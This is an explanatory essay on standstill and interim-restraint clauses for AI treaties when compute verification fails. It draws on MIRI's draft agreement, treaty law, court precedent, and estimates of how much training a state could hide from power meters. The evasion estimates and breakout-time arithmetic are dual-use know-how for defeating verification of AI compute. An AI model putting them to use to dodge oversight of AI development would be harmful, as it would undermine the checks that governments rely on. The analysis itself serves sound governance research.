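# Standstill and interim restraint clauses for AI treaties when verification breaks down

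## What is a standstill clause, and when would it apply?

Under a standstill clause, the parties to an agreement promise not to start or expand listed activities for a limited time. Some versions also require them to stop activities already under way. Lenders sign standstills so that nobody calls in a debt while the borrower renegotiates, and trade negotiators have promised not to raise new barriers while talks continue. In a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), the listed activities might be large training runs, the installation of new chips and the expansion of data centres. The clause would apply when the parties discover that one of their ways of checking on each other no longer works.

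No AI treaty of this kind is in force. Any such treaty would have to rely on verification methods that are new and in several cases unbuilt, so it is reasonable to plan for verification to fail at some point.

### What a treaty would limit, and how the parties would check

Developers train a model, which means creating or changing it, and then run it for users, which is called inference. Both take large numbers of specialised chips. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a stock of chips is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. A treaty could forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP, as a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would do. It could also cap each party's stock of chips or restrict the building of data centres.

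These limits apply to quantities, which are only loosely related to danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of a training run as a proxy for risk. They suggest that an ideal agreement might let a developer proceed only with an internationally approved safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but they think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect verification of a FLOP limit would not establish whether the limit addresses the danger that worried the parties.

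To verify compliance, each party has to check that the other's declared computing is what it claims to be, and that the other is not doing undeclared computing, either in spare hours at a known data centre or at a hidden one. One method is compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

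Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six verification layers, a layer being one group of methods for checking compliance:

- security features inside the chips, among them hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a cryptographically signed report about its identity, its state or what it is running
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that measure chips from outside
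- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Scher and Thiergart also describe on-site inspections, in which inspectors count chips and set up cameras. They think states could begin these inspections immediately if they granted each other access.

In Baker and colleagues' design, each of the six verification layers would be enough by itself once fully built, and together they would give a wide margin. The technical layers are still some way from complete, and the researchers expect that a state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research has made substantial progress. States could start using whistleblowing and interviews sooner, but these depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal or how good at lying they are. In an early treaty, the layers would therefore depend on one another, and losing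 one would weaken verification more than it would in the finished design.

### When a layer stops working

Degraded verification is the state in which the parties can no longer rely on at least one verification layer while the treaty remains in force. The layers that still work are the surviving layers. Scher and Thiergart describe a weakness that could cause this. A chip can prove roughly where it is by sending replies, signed with a private key, to servers around the world that time them. Anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even if no one is caught doing this, the layer becomes unreliable once the parties know that extraction is feasible, because they cannot tell a real reply from a forged one. They also have reason to doubt the reports they accepted in earlier months.

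Such a failure may not be the fault of any party to the treaty. The chipmaker may have made a design error, or an outside hacker may have stolen a key. But one of the parties may also have planted the flaw, and the evidence needed to determine the cause may take months to gather or never turn up. A standstill clause is mainly meant for situations in which no party has been shown to be at fault. One of them may still be responsible, and most of the difficulty in drafting the clause comes from that uncertainty.

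Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could define a party's refusal to cooperate with the investigation as a procedural violation. They add that other parties could then presume that it has also committed a substantive violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

A standstill is one kind of interim restraint, which is any temporary limit that parties observe, by legal duty or by choice, while a fuller arrangement is missing or not working. It is easily confused with several other steps diplomats take when a treaty is in trouble.

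| Response | What happens to the treaty's limits | Does it rest on somebody's fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill | They tighten for a time, because the parties add a freeze to the limits they already have | No |
| Suspension | They loosen for a time: one or more parties stop performing some or all of their obligations, and the treaty survives | Often, since another party's serious breach is a common ground |
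| Withdrawal | They end for the party that leaves | Not necessarily |
| Finding of violation | They stay as they are, but another party or an agreed body concludes that a named party broke them | Yes |

The distinction between a standstill and a suspension matters most in practice because the two have opposite effects. A party that has lost confidence in the checks may want to suspend its obligations until the checks work again. Under a standstill clause, it instead accepts more obligations, on the understanding that the other side does the same.

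A working standstill clause needs a trigger, a test for restoration, and a default outcome. The trigger is the event or decision that brings the clause into operation. The test for restoration is an accepted finding that the broken verification layer, or an agreed substitute, again gives enough assurance. The default outcome determines whether the freeze lapses, continues, or is replaced by something harsher if a deadline passes without agreement.

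### Party A and Party B

Suppose Party A has 500,000 H100-equivalents and Party B has 100,000. Their treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but does not restrict inference. These figures are illustrative. Each party relies on hardware attestation for evidence of what the other's chips are running. Each also has power sensors in the other's data centres and sends inspectors there. Then both governments learn that the attestation is unreliable, though the sensors and inspections still work.

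An H100 in a well-run training job performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. That is 1.6 per cent of A's available chip-hours for a year, and 8 per cent of B's. For compute accounting to rule out a violation over the year, A must account for more than 98 per cent of its chips' time and B for more than 92 per cent. This standard is hard to meet even when attestation works, and it is harder for the party with more chips.

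Without attestation, inspectors can still confirm that A's chips are where A declared them and that no new halls have opened, and the sensors still show how heavily the chips are being used. But B can no longer tell whether a busy chip is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise that work. Baker and colleagues would pair the sensors with a trusted cluster, which A and B have not built. The verifier would use this separate, mutually secured set of computers to re-run samples of the declared work.

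If A now diverted a tenth of its chips, it could finish a forbidden run in about 58 days. B would need 289 days with a tenth of its own. These estimates are rough because spreading a run over several sites slows it down, and better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations. Whether a standstill is worth having depends on how the repair time compares with the breakout time, which is the time a party needs to reach a prohibited capability once it stops complying. If engineers can fix the flaw with a software patch in two days, neither party can do much in the meantime. Even with every chip it owns, A would need nearly six days, and it would have to cut off its customers. But if the flaw is in the silicon, Baker and colleagues warn that the chips may need replacing, and for half a million chips that could take a very long time.

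If verification breaks down and A and B carry on as before, either could cheat unseen, and each knows that the other knows this. Baker and colleagues argue that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. So B might start cheating merely because it suspects that A already has. If both parties stop instead, their hardware sits idle and their models are delayed, even if neither caused the breakdown. Their losses also differ. A has more hardware to leave idle, while B, which had hoped to catch up, stays as far behind as it is now.

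A standstill would apply while the parties negotiate how to make more use of the verification layers they have left. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. They also describe limiting the bandwidth of the links between groups of chips, which would make a large distributed training run inefficient but still let the chips answer text queries. Inspectors could monitor this limit without seeing any code. If A and B could agree on something like this in a few days, they might not need a standstill, but two rivals seem more likely to spend months arguing over whose inspectors get access to what. A standstill is practical to monitor during those months because a power sensor can show that a chip is idle much better than it can show what a busy chip is doing.

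### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would check on each other, and those two governments are the obvious candidates for A and B. Their diplomacy on AI has so far produced channels for talking. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

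Neither side has settled how the incident channel would work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, was interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* by the US broadcaster Voice of America. He thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He had in mind events such as an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country.

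The November meetings added little that a treaty could build on. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026, citing the state news agency Xinhua).

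Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest the Shenzhen talks came to producing a rule, but it is a weak one. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed more broadly that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The accounts from Bessent and Xinhua do not support that claim, and without a published text it deserves little weight.

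As of late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had announced no limit on training, chips or data centres, and no means of verifying one. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first session of the dialogue in September, and that the next was set for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

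The incident channel has some bearing on a standstill, because anyone drafting a trigger would face Wu's and Triolo's questions again. A chipmaker or security laboratory would probably be the first to discover a flaw in chip attestation. Someone there would need a duty to report it to a government, and that government would need a duty to tell its rival, when keeping quiet might be very valuable.

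## What do draft AI treaties and treaty law already provide?

One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty has rules for what happens once a flaw in the verification methods is known, but no duty to report such a flaw. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on its fifteen articles. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, by which they mean an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

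Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Parties would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors and instruments would monitor what the chips do. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring and answer to an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China.

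### The power-off rule

Article VII(3) deals most directly with degraded verification. If the technical body assesses that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that AI hardware is free of prohibited activity, the operator must power the hardware off. Inspectors, or another method the technical body approves, must then keep confirming that it stays off.

The rule applies without proof of a violation, so it fits a flaw that may be no party's fault. It is also much harsher than a freeze on new projects, because operators would have to stop inference as well as training. In the example of Party A and Party B, A's customers could lose their service because of a chipmaker's design error.

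However, one broken layer would not automatically trigger the rule. The technical body has to judge the current methods together, and the chips can stay on if the remaining layers give enough assurance. The draft does not define how much is enough. Scher and colleagues seem to have been thinking mainly of the treaty's early years, since they write in their commentary that they expect chips to need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown while remote monitoring is still immature. But the wording would also cover a method that worked for years and then failed.

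The low training limit helps explain why the rule is so strict. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents at full theoretical speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and 1,000 could do it in about twelve days. If inspectors cannot tell training from inference, they would find it nearly impossible to check a ban on new training runs over such short periods, but they could still check a shutdown.

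However, a run that barely crosses the limit would probably not be dangerous by itself. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a buffer. The same 100,000 chips would need nearly twelve days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This suggests that the parties could sometimes safely spend a few days diagnosing the problem before they cut off every user, although the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year.

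### Smaller brakes

Article VII(4) lets the technical body take milder steps, such as restricting the bandwidth between chips, their calculation speed, or the numerical precision they use. Bandwidth limits would hinder training but have little effect on inference. Precision limits would help inspectors distinguish AI work from other computing.

Capping chip speed is useful only if the treaty's training limit is high. If the technical body held A's 500,000 chips to a tenth of their normal speed, A would need 58 days instead of six to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run with its entire stock, giving B almost two months. Under the same cap, A could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. The cap would also make inference ten times slower. A bandwidth limit looks better for both delaying training and preserving inference, provided inspectors can confirm it without the broken verification layer.

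The draft does not require the technical body to try these limits before it orders a shutdown. A sensible body would presumably try them first, because a shutdown is unnecessary if the limits restore enough assurance. But a party that wants its rival's chips powered off could argue that nobody has shown the limits to be good enough.

Under Article VI(2), a plant must halt production of AI chips if tracking and monitoring there are not feasible or not in place. It may resume once the technical body declares the monitoring acceptable, which is the clearest restoration test in the draft. The rule applies plant by plant, so a failure at one need not close the others. But the monitoring covers the whole chain, from high-bandwidth memory and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly, so a failure at a single memory supplier could hold up chips that other companies were ready to finish.

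Other articles meant for routine approval could also work as a standstill. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing each training run above 10²² FLOP, so either country could stop new runs of this size by refusing to sign. Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval, which could delay new installations. However, the draft presumes approval for sales and transfers between parties.

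| Article | What it can stop or slow | Who or what sets it off | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| III(4) | Training above a lowered limit | The Director-General, where inaction poses a security risk | After 30 days, unless the Executive Council approves it |
| IV(2) | New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American or Chinese inspectors withhold approval | Both countries' inspectors approve |
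| V(6) | Transfers of AI chips | The technical body withholds approval | The technical body approves |
| VI(2) | Chip production at a plant | Monitoring is infeasible or missing | The technical body accepts the monitoring |
| VII(3) | All use of the affected chips | The technical body finds too little assurance | No procedure or date |
| VII(4) | Bandwidth, speed or precision | The technical body restricts chips to make verification possible | No procedure or date |

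The thirty-day power lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change training limits, the size of the clusters that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. It is the only one of these measures with an expiry date, but it would do little for A and B because lowering a training limit does not help when inspectors cannot see which chips are training.

### Who decides, and who can refuse

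The technical body makes the assessment that triggers a shutdown, but Article III gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions. On the more natural reading, the United States could therefore block a shutdown of American data centres, and China a shutdown of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues support this reading in their commentary, which says that the technical body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto by any member. A lawyer might still argue that an assessment is a finding of fact and therefore outside the veto.

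Suppose A and B are the two Council members, and A vetoes the order to power off. B can raise a formal concern under Article XI without accusing A of cheating, because the article also covers an "ambiguous situation". A then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, and five days is half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but in five days a 100,000-chip facility running at its full theoretical speed could complete about 43 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

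If the explanation does not satisfy B, B can take the matter to the Council. A has a seat on the Council, and positive decisions need consensus. The Council may order extra monitoring or restrictions, require a party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but only after it determines that someone violated the agreement. Article XI therefore has no remedy when verification breaks down without a violation, and A could block a finding against itself.

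B could also ask for an inspection at short notice, but this too requires Council consensus, and both A and B would have to approve the inspectors. It could refuse to approve A's new training runs, but that would leave the existing chips running. Or it could withdraw from the agreement, which takes 12 months' notice and would oblige B to remove or disable its own covered chip clusters.

B's strongest response would be under Article XII, which allows "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The acting state needs credible evidence of such activities in violation of one of several articles, including Article VII. A broken sensor would not meet that standard, but if a party kept its chips on after a shutdown order, its rival could argue that this did. The Council reviews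 an action for compliance only after a state has decided to take it. Scher and colleagues defend making this threat explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement. But relying on the threat would be very dangerous when neither government knows who caused the flaw.

The veto can also prolong a halt. A chip plant closed under Article VI(2) cannot resume without the technical body's declaration, which a rival on the Council could veto. The draft does not make clear whether a rival could do the same for data centres, because Article VII(3) does not provide for a separate decision to switch the chips back on.

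*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar treaty text. Its Article VII has the same power-off rule, but an international agency makes the assessment and a fifteen-member council supervises it. Most council decisions need only a majority. With ten members present, six votes could approve a technical change, and neither the United States nor China could block it alone. This would make a shutdown easier to impose, but the two governments might be less willing to join. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues justify their two-member Council by arguing that no AI agreement is viable without both countries.

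The texts also set opposite defaults for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the book's version, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer. MIRI's November draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors before training starts. If the inspectors' instruments failed and the parties argued for a month, only the November draft would keep new runs on hold without further action.

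### What the draft leaves out

None of the fifteen articles sets a repair deadline. Article VII(6) makes the technical body responsible for research into better verification and requires parties to support that work, but sets no completion date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by a state, and they think retrofitting existing chips might take one or two years if the chips are already tracked. A shutdown caused by weak hardware could therefore last longer than many chips remain competitive.

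The articles also provide no compensation for owners whose chips are switched off. Scher and colleagues discuss payments for bringing hardware into monitored facilities. They say governments might buy chips or subsidise electricity, and the US government might have to compensate owners under the Fifth Amendment if it seized their property. They do not discuss compensating a company that has complied with the treaty but has to stop serving customers because the checks failed.

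The draft has no instructions for a partial break, such as a flaw that affects only one chip model. The technical body could presumably order that model off and leave the rest running. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the rule more bluntly, saying that a facility must shut down if its chips cannot be verified. This could idle thousands of sound chips because they share a building with unreliable ones. If A uses the flawed model and B has a different supplier, even a shutdown limited to that model would fall entirely on A.

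Military and intelligence data centres may be the hardest cases. Article VII(5) allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less access. This makes the agreement easier for governments to accept while those methods work. But if they fail, these sites have the fewest other verification measures left, and their owners are probably the least willing to switch them off or let inspectors in.

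The agreement also sets no end date for a shutdown. The agreement itself has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses when a whole agreement of this kind should end, but a temporary shutdown needs its own rule.

The two governments could fix these omissions quickly if they agreed, because under Article XIV amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council reaches consensus, with no vote by the other parties. The Council could adopt a repair deadline in the middle of a crisis, but by then each government would know whose chips were affected, and a fair rule would be much harder to agree on than before the flaw appeared.

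### Older and newer drafts

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier and less detailed proposal. It would have governments develop and test infrastructure to swiftly detect and halt dangerous AI development, build the means to enforce the treaty, and share information about risks. They would also negotiate in good faith over an international organisation to enforce the treaty and update its thresholds. These provisions prepare states for an emergency halt, but they do not make the loss of verification a reason for one. MIRI's articles include no rehearsal, but the requirement to test the halt in advance is a good idea, because a government that has rehearsed a shutdown would know which services it would interrupt.

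Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) sets out a policy framework but no treaty articles for states to sign. It combines tamper-proof limits on computation, chip tracking, and rules such as export controls and production caps. It also includes offline licensing, which could stop chips automatically when a licence is not renewed. The pause is meant to prevent dangerous training. Governments could use the same tools after verification breaks down, but they would need a separate agreement on when to use them and when to let the chips run again.

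*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals by the checks and controls they contain. It lists on-site inspectors and approval before training in Miotti's proposal, and inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in Al Ramiah's. Its main groups of policies for controlled facilities are checks on chip activity, audits of declared runs, hardware controls, authorisation and preparation. None of these groups is designed for recovering from a failed check, which reflects the priorities of a field still trying to build the checks.

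MIRI's 2026 publications have not added a fuller clause. Scher and colleagues published a conference version of their paper in July 2026, but it refers readers to the original for the treaty text. The May summary restates the existing rule.

Another 2026 proposal would impose a narrower restriction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their computing capacity, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. If the auditors lost confidence in a cluster, the audit requirement would presumably stop training there and might let inference continue. Gan's summary includes no procedure for failed audits. Some less prominent draft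 may have one, but neither MIRI's publications nor Gan's account of Plan A supplies the repair deadline, compensation and end date missing from the November text.

### When the treaty has no clause

If A and B's treaty had no rule for failed verification, its existing limits would remain in force, and both parties could still do anything those limits permit, such as installing more chips and expanding their data centres. The default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the rules as customary international law.

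The Convention has no general rule that a party may suspend a treaty because it can no longer verify the other side's compliance. The parties can agree to suspend it. A party acting alone might claim that performance has become temporarily impossible, or that circumstances have changed fundamentally. The first argument fits poorly because A can still obey a training limit that B cannot verify, and the second because both governments probably knew when they signed that the technology might fail. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1997, when Hungary used them to justify ending a treaty on dams in the Danube. A material breach can justify suspension or termination, but B would need to show that A committed one.

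If A and B suspended the treaty, Article 72 of the Convention would apply. Its first paragraph releases the parties from performing their suspended obligations towards each other. Its second requires them to refrain from acts tending to obstruct the treaty's resumption. This second duty is the closest general treaty law comes to a standstill, but it applies only while the treaty is suspended.

Article 72(2) probably would not prohibit A from carrying out an ordinary training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP during a suspension. B could argue that the run permanently undermines the treaty, because A cannot untrain a model and can copy it in minutes. A would answer that the suspension released it from the training limit, and that the parties can resume the treaty and ban the next run. If Article 72(2) prohibited everything the treaty prohibited, a suspension would release no one from any obligation.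 A run that made the treaty pointless would be a harder case.

B would have a better claim if A removed power sensors, destroyed chip records or scattered its chips among undeclared sites, because these acts would make verification hard to restart even if both governments wanted to. Article 72(2) is therefore more useful for protecting evidence and the surviving layers of verification than for limiting AI development.

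Article 18 applies before a treaty is in force for a state. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, or has consented to a treaty that is not yet in force, must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Article 18 would not apply to A and B's existing treaty, but if they signed a new protocol to replace the broken attestation, it could protect that protocol while they waited for ratification. Hiding chips that the protocol required A to list might well defeat its purpose, but an ordinary training run probably would not. A state that has only signed can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

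### Could a court order a halt?

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it decides a case. The Court must first find that it appears to have jurisdiction. The applicant must then show that the rights it claims are plausible, that the measures would protect them, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. B could make a reasonable case for irreparable harm, since nobody can reliably recall a model once copies exist. B would have more trouble showing that A was about to start a prohibited run, because the broken verification layer was supposed to provide that evidence.

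If A and B were the United States and China, jurisdiction would be an earlier obstacle. Neither accepts the Court's general compulsory jurisdiction, so the Court could hear the case only if the treaty had a clause sending disputes there or both governments agreed. Scher and colleagues mention that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages referrals to the Court, but their Article XI does not provide for referrals.

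The International Court of Justice can act quickly. In the 1999 LaGrand case, Germany asked it to stop the execution of a German citizen in Arizona, and the Court issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway, and the Court ruled in 2001 that such orders are legally binding. A closer comparison for AI treaties is Australia's 1973 case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court took about six weeks to order France to avoid tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australian territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and resumed testing that summer.

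In six weeks, A could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run with less than a seventh of its chips. Even a one-day order would depend on A's willingness to obey, because the United States and China could each veto any attempt to enforce it through the UN Security Council. An express standstill clause would at least make B's case easier to prove, since B would only have to show that chips were running when the treaty required them to be off.

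## Which activities should be frozen, and can the freeze itself be checked?

A freeze reassures the parties only if the verification layers that still work can confirm it. Those layers can confirm that a chip is idle more reliably than that a busy chip is doing permitted work. A clause that bans training but lets the same chips keep serving customers may therefore give little assurance.

### Busy chips and idle chips

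Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimated how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. They assumed that nobody had falsified the meter's readings and that the operator ran the work it declared, then asked how much extra work could fit within the same reading. The energy an operation uses varies with conditions the meter cannot measure, so quite different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

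Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100, they found that in the worst case a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a way to schedule work that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. Giving the verifier additional powers, such as re-running the declared work, lowered the bound to 0.059.

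Even a hidden share of 0.059 may be too much. If H100s behaved similarly, Party A could hide the work of roughly 29,500 of its 500,000 chips. That would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 to 100 days, depending on how efficiently the chips ran, or a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a day. The verifier would also need a trusted cluster to re-run Party A's work, and no such cluster exists yet.

The energy part of the formula that Kimpson and colleagues derive is, in words:

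hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty about its energy per operation + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

If the operator declares no work, the first term disappears. Kimpson and colleagues do not discuss standstills, but their formula suggests that a meter is much more useful when the chips are supposed to be idle. The overhead term remains, because fans and idle chips still draw some power. A standstill clause should therefore require operators to unplug the chips, so that almost any power use would need an explanation.

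A meter might also help identify what kind of work is running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that tracks the regular rhythm a training run produces in a data centre's power use. The tests use simulated power traces, though, and other kinds of work can resemble training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Inspectors who repeatedly mistook such work for cheating would soon lose the parties' trust.

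Unplugging avoids most of this uncertainty. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could confirm that a whole data centre is off by measuring its power supply, accounting for backup generators and perhaps using thermal imaging. If only some servers are off, cameras or inspectors can check them. The operator could even take the AI chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, where they obviously cannot run. These checks don't rely on reports from the chips, so they would still work if hardware attestation failed. The main drawback of switching off a whole building is that it also stops any unrelated computing inside, so Scher and Thiergart advise operators to keep that computing separate.

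### Comparing the candidates

The table assumes that hardware attestation has failed and the other layers still work. The times are rough estimates.

| Activity | Risk that a freeze removes | How quickly it stops and restarts | What could confirm the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | A new, more capable model | Both almost immediately | Power sensors and inspectors if the chips are unplugged; mainly interviews and whistleblowers if they stay on |
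| Runs already under way | Completion of a partly trained model | Stops in minutes or hours; restarts from a saved copy | Power sensors, unless the chips switch to other work |
| Newly delivered chips | A shorter breakout time | Stops at once; installation resumes over days or weeks | Inspectors, seals and cameras |
| Facility construction | More capacity in later months or years | Stops in days; restarts slowly | Satellites and inspectors |
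| Chip production | Growth in the stock of chips | Stops in days; may take months to recover | Satellites, electricity monitoring and inspectors |
| Inference | Dangerous use of existing models, and cover for hidden training | Both in minutes or hours | Power sensors and inspectors |

A freeze on new training runs addresses the main danger most directly, but drafters would have to define training broadly. Otherwise a party could keep improving an old model and say it had not started a new one. MIRI's draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise treats initial training, later training and inference as activities that governments may need to restrict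 separately.

Letting existing runs finish would reward whoever started the most before the freeze, though it may seem fairer because their owners began them legally. Both parties would recognise this incentive as soon as they heard about the flaw. Stopping a run does not usually destroy the work, because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. A stop can also show up clearly in a data centre's power use. Scher and Thiergart mention that when Meta trained Llama 3.1, its chips changed activity together and the data centre's power use swung by tens of megawatts. A power meter could miss the stop if the operator immediately gave the chips other work, and it could not show whether someone had copied the checkpoint to another site.

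New chips are easier to freeze because inspectors can count them, seal the crates and point a camera at them. Freezing them could help a lot if a big delivery is due. With its 100,000 chips, Party B would need about 29 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and another 100,000 would halve that. If the treaty allows operators to replace broken chips during the standstill, inspectors should take the old ones away or watch their destruction. Otherwise, operators could easily expand by keeping the old chips in use alongside the replacements.

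Data center construction is a poor target for a short standstill because a building can't be used for training until it has chips. Freezing construction matters only if repairing verification may take long enough for builders to finish and operators to install the chips. If the parties have already sealed all new chips, a construction ban adds little protection for the first few months, and contractors may move to other jobs and be hard to get back.

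Stopping chip production would not affect the chips that A and B already have, but it is unusually easy to verify. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could independently confirm that a chip plant had shut down by using satellite images and electricity monitoring, and they see no technological obstacle. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. However, some plants that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. If a plant stopped only its AI production, its electricity use would reveal little, and inspectors would have to look at the chips. The plant could instead keep running and put its finished AI chips in sealed storage. This would protect the parties almost as well during a standstill of a few months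 and avoid spoiling half-finished wafers.

Stopping inference would harm more users and customers than freezing any other activity, because they would lose services that the treaty permits. The case for stopping it depends partly on how capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that inference by existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They also warned that dangerous inference is much harder to detect than new training, and that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Their judgement is now more than a year old and concerns weaker models than today's. But even if the models are harmless, an operator that may run inference has a reason to keep its chips on, and it could be using them for training.

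### Keeping some inference running

The parties could avoid a complete shutdown by unplugging most of the chips and leaving a small number on for customers. Suppose A unplugs 450,000 chips and inspectors confirm it. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on the remaining 50,000 would take 58 days, the same as under a cap on chip speed, or perhaps 23 days with a faster number format. B would be guaranteed this minimum delay without seeing any of A's code or relying on A's claims about what the chips are doing. This seems to be the best compromise if the treaty's limit is high and the repair should take a couple of weeks. Like the speed cap, it would not work with MIRI's much lower limit.

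A bandwidth limit would let more chips serve customers, but it works only against training that needs constant communication between chips. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a large share of this work is inference, which needs little communication, so a bandwidth limit may not slow it much. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better distributed training methods could make such limits ineffective. A bandwidth limit is therefore more useful against a large model's initial training than against later improvements, and the parties should not treat it as a full substitute for unplugging chips.

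### How soon the freeze has to begin

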